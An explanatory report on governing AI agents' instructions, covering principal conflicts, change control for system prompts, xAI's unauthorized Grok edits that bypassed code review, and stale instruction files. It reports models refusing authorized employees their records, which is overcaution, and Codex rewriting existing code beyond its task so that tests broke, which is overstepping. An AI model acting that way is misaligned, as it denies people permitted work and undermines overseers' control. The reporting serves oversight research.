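
Researchers use the term "principal" for a party whose instructions an agent is supposed to act on. In the simplest case, the agent has one principal and also deals with an outside counterparty, such as a vendor, that wants something else. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents PrincipalBench, a benchmark of 75 multi-turn tasks for this case. The agent takes instructions from its principal in one channel and talks in another to the counterparty, which presses it for information or concessions. The agent fails if it gives way or if it becomes so guarded that it refuses its principal's reasonable requests.

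When a retailer's refund agent talks to a customer, it needs to know what the retailer wants. If finance wants to send vouchers for late parcels and legal wants to pay cash, the agent can't work out which to offer from the instruction "be loyal to the retailer".

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act for people who disagree. In its formulation, the agent scores how well each permitted action serves each person, weights the scores by person, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent can compensate a customer for a late parcel with either cash or a voucher. Cash is worth 10 points to legal, 0 to finance and 2 to support, while a voucher is worth 4, 6 and 8. With equal weights, the voucher wins by 18 points to 12. If legal counts three times as much as each of the others, cash wins by 32 to 26. The formula does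 not determine the weights, so somebody has to set them before the agent can calculate the totals.

Yang and colleagues gave 26 models conflicting requests from simulated employees, whose ranks were set in advance and visible to the model. For example, the chief executive orders a halt to new model development, while an engineer asks to continue it and write about the progress on a personal blog. The model had to decide which instructions to accept and then carry them out. The score for choosing instructions penalizes both accepting one the model should reject and rejecting one it should accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 97.3 out of 100. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.4 scored 74.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9.

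Conflict also made models worse at carrying out the instructions. When the employees' requests were compatible, GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied them 94.2% of the time, compared with 86.8% when they conflicted. For Qwen3.5-397B, the figures were 92.4% and 82.0%, and for GLM-5.3 they were 94.2% and 91.2%. When departments disagree, an agent may therefore make more mistakes even if it knows whose instructions should take priority.

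Repeated requests could also make some models less reliable. In another test, the model had to protect confidential records, such as salaries, from employees without permission, who sometimes falsely claimed to have it. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting the records fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for protecting them but only 60.4 for helping employees who did have permission. A retailer that looked only at protection scores could choose an agent that withholds financial figures from its own finance department.

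Yang and colleagues invented these employees and companies and gave the models everyone's rank. No department at the retailer outranks another, so the experiment shows only how well an agent might apply a decision about precedence after the retailer has made one. The interfaces they tested also had no separate role for each person. They put all the requests into one user message with names attached, and the models had to rely on those names.

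The retailer might try to avoid a shared text by giving finance, support and counsel an agent each and letting the agents work out an answer. This would restore some of the local decision-making that Cyert and March described. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with groups of cooperating agents in different roles, on 12 consulting and software tasks that set business goals against safety guidelines. The groups got better business results but followed their behavior specification less closely. The paper recommends testing such groups separately, since a single agent's behavior may not predict theirs. It didn't test agents that represent rival departments, but a retailer that split its refund agent this way would have reason to check whether counsel's limits still held.

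Yang and colleagues warn against copying the fixed ranking in their test. They argue that in a real company, an agent should take authority from an explicit, auditable policy based on who owns a matter, who has delegated it and who has consented, and that people should be able to contest its decisions. Ranking people by seniority alone could strengthen whoever is already powerful. At the retailer, it would also make the agent follow the chief executive's opinion on who is liable for a late parcel, even when counsel has written the opposite.

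## How a change is proposed, tested, approved and released

Suppose the retailer's finance director decides to give customers 45 days to ask for a refund instead of 30. The new wording still has to reach the agent. Change control is the procedure for proposing, reviewing, testing, approving and releasing such an edit, and for recording what happened. Software teams have worked this way for decades, and a company that keeps its specifications as text files can use the same tools.

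| Step | What goes in | Who can block the edit | How the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Old and new wording, the reason, every file that contains the rule | The maintainer | Someone forgets a copy |
| Review | The new wording and the text around it | Finance and counsel | Reviewers approve without reading, or someone gets around them |
| Tests on past cases | Old refund requests, with the answers finance now wants | The quality manager in support | The cases don't include the problem |
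| Limited release | A small share of live conversations | The head of support | Too few conversations to show a problem |
| Record | The exact text, model and settings in use | Software that refuses to run unrecorded text | The record leaves out something the agent read |
| Rollback | The previous version | Nobody, if the engineer on duty may act alone | The harm is done, or the old text no longer fits |

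### One edit to the refund window

An analyst in finance opens the file in version control, software that keeps every past version of a file and records who changed it and when. She changes 30 to 45 and submits a pull request that gives the director's reason. The old number also appears on the help page, in the returns skill and in the system prompt, so the maintainer should hold the edit until it updates those places too.

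Searching the company's own repository may not find every copy of an instruction. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) examines text files that tell agents to do recurring jobs on GitHub, such as investigating failed tests. Of 365 projects, 108 (29.6%) used at least one instruction file from another repository. Among files with at least 120 days of history, 78.2% still received updates in the fourth month, so a change procedure has to be quick and easy enough to use repeatedly.

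An agent can propose a change to other agents' instructions. In the repository for the .NET programming platform, one agent checks the work of two others every day and proposes edits to their instructions. After a change that one of the two tried to make to a cryptography test was rejected, the checking agent proposed a rule that such cases go to the experts in that area. The rule reached the other agents only after a review.

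The repository then holds the edit until the required reviewers approve it. Finance confirms the number, and counsel checks that the exception for faulty goods is still there. But reviewers usually look at the changed lines, and "45" can look right even if it conflicts with the tone guide. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a programming bug from March 2026 that got past several human and automated reviews as well as the tests. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had the related repositories for context, though Opus 4.6 did not. That bug was in code, but it suggests that reviewers of prose should also see the whole text that the agent will receive.

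Next, the retailer runs the new text on old refund requests. The old decisions are now wrong for customers who wrote between day 31 and day 45, so finance should write down the right ones. An engineer who misunderstood the rule while editing the prompt would build the same misunderstanding into the tests. Each case needs several runs, since an agent may answer the same request differently each time. The tests can still miss a problem. If the edit causes a mistake in 1% of requests, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of those mistakes. Past cases also can't show how customers will react to the new rule, such as whether some will wear a coat for six weeks and then return it.

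In a limited release, the agent follows the new text with a small share of customers and the old text with everyone else. Suppose the agent handles 90% of requests correctly and the edit lowers that to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the retailer needs about 1,000 conversations under the new text. If it gets 10,000 requests a month and sends 5% of them to the new version, collecting that many takes two months. In a one-week trial, the retailer would detect a disastrous drop but probably not one of this size.

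The version in force is the exact text that governed an agent when it acted. For the refund agent, it includes the system prompt, the skill and the policy the agent loaded. A useful record also includes the model and the limits on the agent's tools. A version number for the system prompt alone wouldn't show whether the agent had retrieved the 30-day policy or the 45-day one. The retailer needs this record to explain an old decision to a customer, and a court may want it too.

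Anthropic keeps a public record of this kind for its consumer apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points to the page for Claude Haiku 4.5, which shows the original prompt from October 15, 2025 and an update from January 18, 2026. The published prompts don't include everything the model reads; according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), they leave out the descriptions of its tools.

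*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a way to make the record binding. When the company registers an agent, software computes a hash from the agent's definition, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The software computes the hash again at the start of each task and stops the agent if the two don't match. If a platform engineer changed 30 to 300 on his own, the refund agent would go offline before the change reached any customers, unless he could also register the new version himself.

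Rollback restores the previous version. The engineer on duty can do this without asking, since the company has already approved the old text. It won't recover refunds that the agent has already paid, and customers who read "45 days" on the help page will expect the retailer to honor it. Rollback also becomes harder as other edits accumulate. If marketing has meanwhile added "you have a month and a half to change your mind" to the tone guide, the restored 30-day rule will contradict it.

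### An approved edit that made Claude Code worse

Anthropic's April 2026 post-mortem describes an edit that passed its tests and still did harm. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to its coding agent's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, saw no decline in scores on the evaluations it ran, and released it with the new model on April 16.

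Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20. It concluded that the limit had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

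Complaints began six weeks before the line was added, and Anthropic traced those early complaints to two other changes. On March 4 it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and on March 26 it had released the bug that got through the reviews, which made Claude lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation. A retailer that changes its refund window, tone guide and model in the same week would have the same trouble.

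A 3% drop on one evaluation is small, and the post-mortem doesn't estimate how many users noticed it. But weeks of testing missed it because the tests didn't measure what the line damaged. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, along with new tools to make those edits easier to review and audit. Changes that might make the model less capable will also get a waiting period and a gradual release. Anthropic wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code, because employees on internal test versions hadn't encountered the problems customers reported.

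### Why edits interact

Kaptein and colleagues give a formula for what happens when a company keeps adding rules. In their paper, a policy is a software check that runs before an agent acts. Its inputs are the agent's identity, what the agent has done so far, what it proposes to do next, and what the company's other agents have been doing. Its output, written π_j for policy j, is the probability that the proposed action would violate that policy. The same inputs always produce the same output.

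The combined score for an action is

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j).

Here 1 − π_j is the probability that the action complies with policy j. The product of these probabilities is the probability that it complies with every policy, and 1 minus that product is the probability that it violates at least one. If a refund has a 0.05 probability of violating each of ten policies, the combined score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

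Suppose the retailer refers a refund to a clerk whenever the score reaches 0.30. With six such policies the score is 0.26, and the agent pays. Someone in compliance then adds a seventh that looks as harmless as the rest, and the score rises to just over 0.30. Every refund of this kind now waits for a clerk, though no single policy would have caused that. The author of the seventh may never have seen the other six. Kaptein and colleagues list this among the problems they have not solved, and say the tools to manage it do not yet exist.

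The formula gives the true probability only if the policies' violations are independent. If all ten policies react to the same suspicious detail, the real chance of a violation could be as low as 0.05, and if no two violations can occur together, it is 0.50. The individual scores are also unreliable as probabilities, because in the software the paper describes they indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has checked them against actual violation rates. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its authors work at Kyvvu, the company that makes the software. The formula is more useful as a warning that risk accumulates across policies than as a forecast of how often violations will occur.

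Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in flag-only mode before enforcing it. The software computes and logs the scores but doesn't act on them, so the company can see which actions the policy would have stopped in a representative sample of past activity. The researchers also recommend logging which version of the policies applied at each step, because a change to a policy affects every agent at once. The retailer can test a new prompt in a similar way by having the agent draft answers that no customer sees and comparing them with the answers it sent.

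This arithmetic doesn't cover the sentences in a prompt. Kaptein and colleagues don't count prompts as policies, because a prompt makes a bad action less likely but can't stop it. But sentences in a prompt interact, as Anthropic's length limit did, and nobody has a formula for that. A prompt of ten sentences contains 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, too many to test after every edit. Removing one line at a time, as Anthropic did, shows what each line does alongside the current wording of the others, so the results may not hold after the next edit.

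### Emergency edits

Suppose that early on a Sunday morning, the refund agent starts paying anyone who mentions a lawyer. The engineer on duty can't wait until Monday for counsel and finance to approve a fix, so the retailer needs a faster way to make urgent changes and should decide in advance which changes it covers.

Switching off the refund tool is safest, because the agent loses a power but can still pass customers to a person. Restoring the last approved version is nearly as safe. Writing a new sentence is riskier, because a tired engineer's untested wording would affect every customer. If the retailer permits this at all, it could require a second person to agree and have the sentence expire after two days unless finance and counsel approve it. An emergency edit without an expiry date tends to become permanent, because nobody has an urgent reason to review it once the agent works properly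 again.

If the software that compares hashes is unavailable, the retailer must either stop its agents or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the only acceptable default where regulators require guarantees. When a refund agent stops, customers have to wait for a clerk. That is tolerable for an hour, but if it happens every week, managers have a reason to turn the checks off. A retailer can also count its emergency edits. If a third of all changes take the fast route, either the ordinary route is too slow or people are calling routine changes emergencies.

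### xAI's two unauthorized edits

In February and May 2025, employees of Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without approval. The February edit added an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users noticed the instruction because Grok would show them its prompt, and xAI removed it. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

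Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved, and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said the system was working as it should, since users could see the prompt and had caught the problem. But they caught it only after the edit had gone live. The employee had been able to release the edit alone, which a required second approval would have prevented whether or not the employee had absorbed the company's culture.

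The second edit went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, and Grok's account on X began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions a user who asked about a picture of a dog and got a long reply about the killing of white farmers. xAI said somebody had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, and had circumvented its code review process. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out that xAI didn't name the person, describe exactly what had changed, or explain how the edit had got around the review. The public therefore can't tell whether an administrator used a legitimate override, the prompt sat somewhere the review didn't cover, or a reviewer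 approved the edit carelessly, and each of these would need a different fix.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, to add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

For a while xAI kept its promise to publish its prompts, though not completely. It posted them that month. In July, after another episode of extremist replies, xAI blamed instructions that Willison noticed had never appeared in the published history (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). xAI was copying the text over by hand, so he called for a repository that updates automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Willison reports that xAI posted a correction to Grok 4's prompt later that month. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still credited xAI with regular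 releases, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models.

Publication then seems to have stopped. In late May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, listed the last change as six months old. Grok's prompts probably changed during that time, since the product was under active development. In April, Willison (2026) had written in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems.

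The other two promises are harder to judge. xAI has not publicly described its new checks in a way that an outsider could verify. The faulty instructions were live for 16 hours in July before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), so if the monitoring team existed by then, it was slow to stop them.

Publishing a prompt helps outsiders find a bad edit after its release, but it doesn't prevent the edit. Required review can prevent one if nobody can bypass it, and so can software that blocks unapproved text. Publishing the prompt also reveals only one of the ways a company can change what a model does. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025 Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or adjustments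 to the model's output. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those methods too.

### The same text with a different model

A company's agents can also behave differently when the provider replaces the model, even if nobody edits the specification. Nothing changes in the retailer's repository, so nobody opens a pull request and no reviewer is notified.

Upgrading a model can have a large effect even when its instructions stay the same. When Yang and colleagues tested which employees' instructions models would accept, GPT-5.4 did much worse than the older GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than either. The tests didn't follow a real firm through an upgrade, but if a firm had moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the new model might have followed its ranking of departments much less reliably. A later upgrade might then have fixed the problem for reasons the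 firm didn't control.

Instructions written for one model can also be wrong for the next. Anthropic says each model behaves a little differently, and it spends time before every release adjusting Claude Code for the new model. The length limit was a response to an upgrade. Anthropic has since added guidance to its own CLAUDE.md file so that edits meant for one model apply only to that model. Willison reports that Claude Code's system prompt recently shrank by 80% and that lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the newest models' work. Counsel's list of things the refund agent must never say may have been necessary for an older model and may now make the agent's answers worse. Counsel would understandably be reluctant to delete any of it, and only a test can show which sentences the agent still needs.

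The retailer should therefore treat a new model as an edit to the specification. If the provider offers a fixed version of the old model, the retailer can keep using it while testing the new model on past cases and then on a small share of customers. The head of support can delay the switch, though not forever, because providers eventually retire old models. The hash check described by Kaptein and colleagues would detect the switch only if the agent's registered definition includes the exact model version.

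Providers can also change their own rules and messages, and the retailer may not hear about it. Running the past cases every week, even when nobody has edited anything, would reveal some of these changes. It would also give the retailer a baseline for distinguishing the effect of an edit from normal weekly variation.

### Document control and financial controls

Companies had procedures for controlling written instructions long before they used AI agents. The best known are in ISO 9001, an international quality management standard that many manufacturers and service firms follow. *Documented Information as per ISO 9001:2015* (2019) reproduces its clauses. A controlled document must be identifiable, for example by a title, date or reference number, and somebody must review and approve it "for suitability and adequacy". The company must make it available where people need it, protect it from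 improper use, control changes to it, and decide how long to keep it.

ISO 9001 largely lets each company decide how much documentation it needs to plan, run and control its processes, according to IAQG's *ISO9001 2015 Guidance on Documented Information* (2019). A company could therefore be certified without ever having asked whether its agent's system prompt is a controlled document. A new edition of the standard came out on September 16, 2026, according to NSF's *ISO 9001:2026 published on September 16, 2026*. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* describes the revision as mostly editorial, though DNV's *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage* said the draft strengthened the requirements on managing changes.

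The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Control of documents* contains two duties that fit agents well. An organization must prevent the unintended use of obsolete documents, which is the problem with the forgotten "30 days" in the system prompt. It must also identify outside documents and control their distribution. For the retailer, the most important of these is the provider's specification, and probably nobody at the company tracks which version applies.

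ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the management of AI systems. ISO gives its management standards a common structure, so the rules for documents are nearly the same as in ISO 9001. ISO/IEC 42001 adds an assessment of the system's impact on people and a list of controls that includes testing, deployment, monitoring and logs. A company chooses which of these controls apply and has to justify any it leaves out.

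Financial reporting has stricter practices for changing software. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of companies listed in the US to assess their controls over financial reporting, and auditors look at who can change the software that produces the figures. The usual controls require that each change be tested and approved, and they separate duties so that the person who writes a change can't release it alone. xAI's February edit would not have met any of these requirements.

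The quality standards are designed for documents that a trained person reads. That person may notice a mistake in a procedure, so it is enough to ensure that the right people approved it and that everyone has the current copy. Financial controls are designed for computers, which will carry out the mistake. An agent is more like the computer than the worker, and a refund agent moves money, so the retailer would do better to start from the financial controls and add the quality standards' rules on obsolete copies. But financial controls suit software that gives the same result every time, so that one passing test is meaningful, whereas an agent may pass a test one day and fail it the next.

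### How much delay a review is worth

While the 45-day rule waits for approval, some customers don't get refunds that the finance director wants them to have. Suppose this happens to 15 customers a day, and that one unreviewed edit in ten has a serious flaw that causes 60 requests a day to be mishandled for ten days before anyone notices. A flawed edit would then affect 600 customers, so the average unreviewed edit would affect 60. A review that catches 80% of the flaws would protect an average of 48 customers per edit, which is about how many would miss out on refunds during three days of delay. If the review took three weeks, 315 customers would miss out.

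The answer depends heavily on how fast the retailer notices a mistake. If it catches a flawed edit within a day, an unreviewed edit harms only six customers on average, and the review is worth about eight hours. Spending on monitoring and rollback therefore makes it safe to approve edits faster. It also helps with flaws that no reviewer would have spotted, like the one in Anthropic's length limit.

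These figures weight every mishandled request equally, but many mistakes are worse than a delay. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer, she can still get her money the following week, but the retailer can't take back an address that the agent gave to a stranger. xAI could delete a sentence from Grok's prompt in minutes, but not what Grok had already told people. The length of a review should depend on what the agent could do if the edit is flawed, which isn't always obvious from the edit's size. Changing "30" to "45" has a limited worst case, but nobody can say in advance how much it might cost to add "use your judgment with loyal customers", even though that edit looks gentler.

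The calculation also leaves out the ways people get around slow approval. They keep private prompts, call ordinary edits emergencies, or use an administrator's password. The employee who made xAI's February edit apparently thought it would help. If the retailer's ordinary process takes a day for a small edit, employees have little reason to avoid it, and counsel can save her time for the few edits that let the agent do something new.

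## What agents do when the specification is out of date

Change control covers proposed edits, but a specification can also become wrong when nobody edits it, because the company changes. If the retailer switches couriers or moves its returns depot, a sentence that was correct when it was written can become a stale instruction that misleads the agent. Researchers have studied stale instructions almost entirely in coding agents, because they can compare an instruction file with the code it describes.

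### How common stale instructions are

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 441 private repositories at 27 companies and found that developers had never modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files after first committing them. Developers appear more likely to update such files in public repositories. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled 2,303 instruction files and found that 59% to 67%, depending on the coding tool, had changed in more than one commit. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of 22,854 popular, active repositories, found that developers had edited the instructions after creating them in 81.8% of the repositories with an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file.

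These figures conflict less than they seem to. The company study counted settings, skills and packaged commands as well as instruction files, and people may have less reason to revise those. It covered about 14 months, so the newest files had little time to change. Only 217 of its 441 repositories had any of these files. Zarzycki's repositories all had at least 1,000 stars and activity in the previous 90 days, which favors projects that people edit often. Companies may well neglect their files more than popular open-source projects do, but nobody has compared the same kind of file in both over the same period.

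The number of edits is a poor guide to whether a file is out of date, because a file can stay correct for a year without an edit, and people can edit it every week without touching an outdated line. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 later commits by hand and found that 66 added instructions, while at most 19 deleted any. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three outdated lines that had survived 2, 4 and 13 later edits to their files.

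A more direct method is to look for references to things that no longer exist. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing documentation checker on 356 public repositories. It flagged at least one stale reference, such as a renamed function or a deleted script, in 23.0% of them. Only 1.27% of the references were stale, but repositories had about 50 references on average, and one stale reference was enough for a repository to count. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flags and found that 64% were genuine. The method also missed references that developers had added in later edits. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as evidence that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

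Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are, across 3,346 projects. They estimate that 2.2% were wrong, and slightly more than half of those had been wrong from the start. About 1% of correct statements went stale each month. Developers fixed 61% of the stale ones, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The others had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

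Most lines are therefore correct at any given time, although many files contain at least one that isn't. All these checks cover only names that a program can search for. Nobody has measured how often a refund window or an escalation rule is out of date, and a program can't determine that by searching a folder.

### Agents follow an outdated convention even when they notice it

The coding agents that Xu and Wu tested followed an outdated file over the existing code in 90.1% of choices. In 79 of Claude Code's 80 runs without the added sentence about precedence, its final reply pointed out that the file and the code disagreed, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs matched the file. One reply faulted the existing modules, saying they "go against CLAUDE.md". Claude Code followed the file less than half the time for only two of the 16 kinds of convention, the handling of money and of configuration.

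Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 replies, and in 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the outdated file. Those runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. A refund agent with permission to edit the retailer's website could make a similar mistake by changing the help page from 45 days back to 30.

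The sentence that gave existing code precedence also asked the agent to report each inconsistency. With that sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs with the sentence, and neither rewrote existing code in those runs.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found the same obedience to a written engineering standard. The standard might, for example, require amounts of money in whole cents while the code in the same repository used fractions of a dollar. In all 39 trials, agents followed the standard on every decision where the two conflicted. They also did so when the researchers swapped the two practices, so that the standard required the worse one.

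Mohammadi and colleagues then measured how a wrong standard affects agents' choices, in 30 trials with 3,385 decisions. Agents chose the better practice 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with no standard and only the code as an example, and never with a wrong standard. The researchers conclude that deleting an outdated file is better than keeping it.

The 33% result is also a reason to be cautious about deleting an outdated specification, because the agents had good examples in front of them and mostly didn't copy them. Xu and Wu's agents copied the code in nine out of ten choices when instructed to. The experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but agents apparently need to be told that the surrounding practice is worth copying.

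### A stale line can cost work without spoiling the result

An outdated convention produces no error message, since code that uses `print` runs as well as code that uses a logging tool. But when a path is outdated, the agent looks for a folder that isn't there. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested three real lines of this kind from active open-source projects: a command for running tests in a folder that had moved, a set of steps for adding a component, and the location of a file.

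The researchers asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix 22 small bugs. They ran each task with the stale line, with a corrected line and with no line, for 732 runs in all.

| Line | Runs that used the old path when the line was stale | When it was corrected | When it was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
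| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The effect of an outdated line depended on whether the task led the agent to it. Every fix ended with a test, so the test command came up in nearly every run. In the second case, agents used the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, but in only 16 of 40 when it named the broken function. In the third case, no task required the file, so the wrong location listed for it did no harm.

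The agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with an outdated line in their instructions and in 240 of 244 with a corrected one. With an outdated test command, Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls instead of 5.8, although this result was exploratory and the researchers couldn't detect a difference in the other cases. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with that command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. Sonnet had passed the output through another command that shortened it, and the system then reported success. Sonnet later found and ran the tests, but an agent that stopped at the first apparent success would have delivered an unchecked fix.

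The results alone would not have shown a reader that the line was wrong. In 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent mentioned the problem in its final reply. None of these agents recommended correcting the instruction, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The agents did nothing wrong by leaving the file alone, since their task was to fix a bug, but the next agent would read the same incorrect line.

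Stale instructions at the retailer can fail with or without an error. If the returns skill contains a dead link to the courier's booking page, the agent gets an error and may find the new page by itself. If the system prompt contains an old refund window, the refund tool works normally, the agent politely refuses the customer, and the transcript looks like any other. The second kind of failure is more dangerous because no error alerts the agent to the problem.

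### Whether a neglected file is better than none

A company that can't keep its files current might wonder whether to have any. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues have some evidence on this from a separate sample to the one they used to count edits. They compared 509 open-source repositories that had adopted coding agents with similar repositories that had not, and looked mainly at projects in which agents were the first AI coding tool.

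After those projects adopted agents, cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in projects without AI configuration files and by 27% in projects with them. Warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults rose by 24% and 14%, respectively. Both groups also produced more code.

The files may not have caused the better results. Projects with files were also more popular, and their developers may have reviewed code more strictly or used better models. Only 3.8% of the projects with files in the main comparison had committed their first one before the month they adopted agents. The study also measured only whether files existed, not whether their contents were good or up to date. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

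Keeping an old file is compatible with the finding that a wrong standard is worse than none, because most lines in a neglected file are probably still right. Suppose a line has a probability p of being stale. Going by the scores of Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent follows the better practice 100 × (1 − p) percent of the time if the line is kept and 33% of the time if it is deleted. Deleting the line unread is therefore better only if p is above 67%. The scores come from a few coding conventions, and a refund agent without a rule might guess better or worse than 33%. But the threshold is high enough that a company with old files should correct the lines it knows to be wrong before it considers deleting everything.

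### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behavior to the ranking of instructions above tool output. The ranking protects agents against planted commands, but it also gives an outdated line in the specification priority over the code it once described.

The results fit this explanation. Claude Code followed the file after noticing the conflict, so it didn't follow the file because it had missed the conflict. Codex followed the file even more often, although it receives the file without Claude Code's emphatic introduction, so an agent can follow the file without that introduction.

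Mohammadi and colleagues left open whether the standard won because of its authority, its form or the order in which agents read things. Xu and Wu's experiment doesn't fully separate these, since only the file's convention was written in words. A cleaner test would give agents the same written sentence, once as an instruction and once in a document they open with a tool.

The retailer would want to see that test, because both of its sources are written sentences. The refund agent gets Finance's new 45-day policy, the canonical version, through a document lookup, but the forgotten "30 days" is still in its system prompt. If the agent chooses between them by channel, it will follow the system prompt, the more trusted one, and refuse a refund on day 41 even after reading the new policy. Telling the agent to apply the policy from the lookup would help, but an engineer should also delete the old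 number.

### Why practice should not always win

Xu and Wu recommend that makers of coding agents use the system prompt to give existing code precedence for every user. An equivalent rule would have a refund agent follow the company's actual practice whenever a written instruction differs from it.

Suppose the retailer's clerks have for years asked customers to email a photo of their bank card before a refund. The company's lawyers decide this is a security risk and add a rule against it. The agent can search two years of transcripts, and in nearly all of them a clerk asks for the photo. If past practice takes precedence over the written rule, the agent will keep asking. Companies usually write compliance rules to change what people are already doing, so when a rule is new, almost all past practice contradicts it.

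The experiment could not have revealed this problem. The file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, so a sentence that favors the code could only help. If half of the conflicts at another company came from outdated text and half from new rules that people hadn't yet put into practice, the sentence would cause about as many wrong decisions as it prevented.

Ghimire and Damian provide evidence that the second kind of conflict occurs in real projects. They checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written. In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. So these rules had not gone out of date, and several described a change that the team was still making. One project's file told agents not to use a library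 of interface components because the team was removing it. The code used the library in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and in 74 when the study ended.

An agent that followed existing code over the written rule would have added a 75th. Ghimire and Damian didn't test agents told to do this, but of the 7,480 later commits they examined to code that the rules covered, only 14 clearly added a new violation. This doesn't prove that the rules prevented violations, since the developers might have avoided the old libraries anyway. But it does show that people and agents can follow a rule even when the old code around it doesn't. If agents do this because they rank written instructions above code, the same tendency makes new rules effective and outdated ones harmful.

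Relying on practice also calls for more care outside software, because the records of it are less likely to have been checked. Code in a working project has usually passed tests, and often a colleague's review. The refund agent would infer practice from transcripts and order records, which include clerks' mistakes, favors to friends, whatever customers typed, and the clerk's remark "good customer, be generous."

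### Rules and descriptions

When a specification doesn't match what an agent finds, which one the agent should trust depends on whether the mismatched sentence is a description or a rule. A description is wrong if it differs from the facts. Xu and Wu give the example "We use print for progress messages," which an agent can check by opening a file. A rule states what people or agents should do, so if practice differs from it, the practice may be wrong. Their example is "Run the tests before you commit," which remains a rule even if nobody has run a test for a month.

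The refund agent's texts contain both kinds, along with copies and transitional rules that are easy to misread.

| Sentence | Kind | What should win in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "Never ask for a photo of a bank card." | Rule | The sentence, whatever clerks used to do |
| "Parcels arrive within three days." | Description | The courier's tracking records |
| "Refunds within 45 days," in finance's policy | Rule | The policy |
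| "Refunds within 30 days," in the system prompt | Copy of a rule | Finance's policy |
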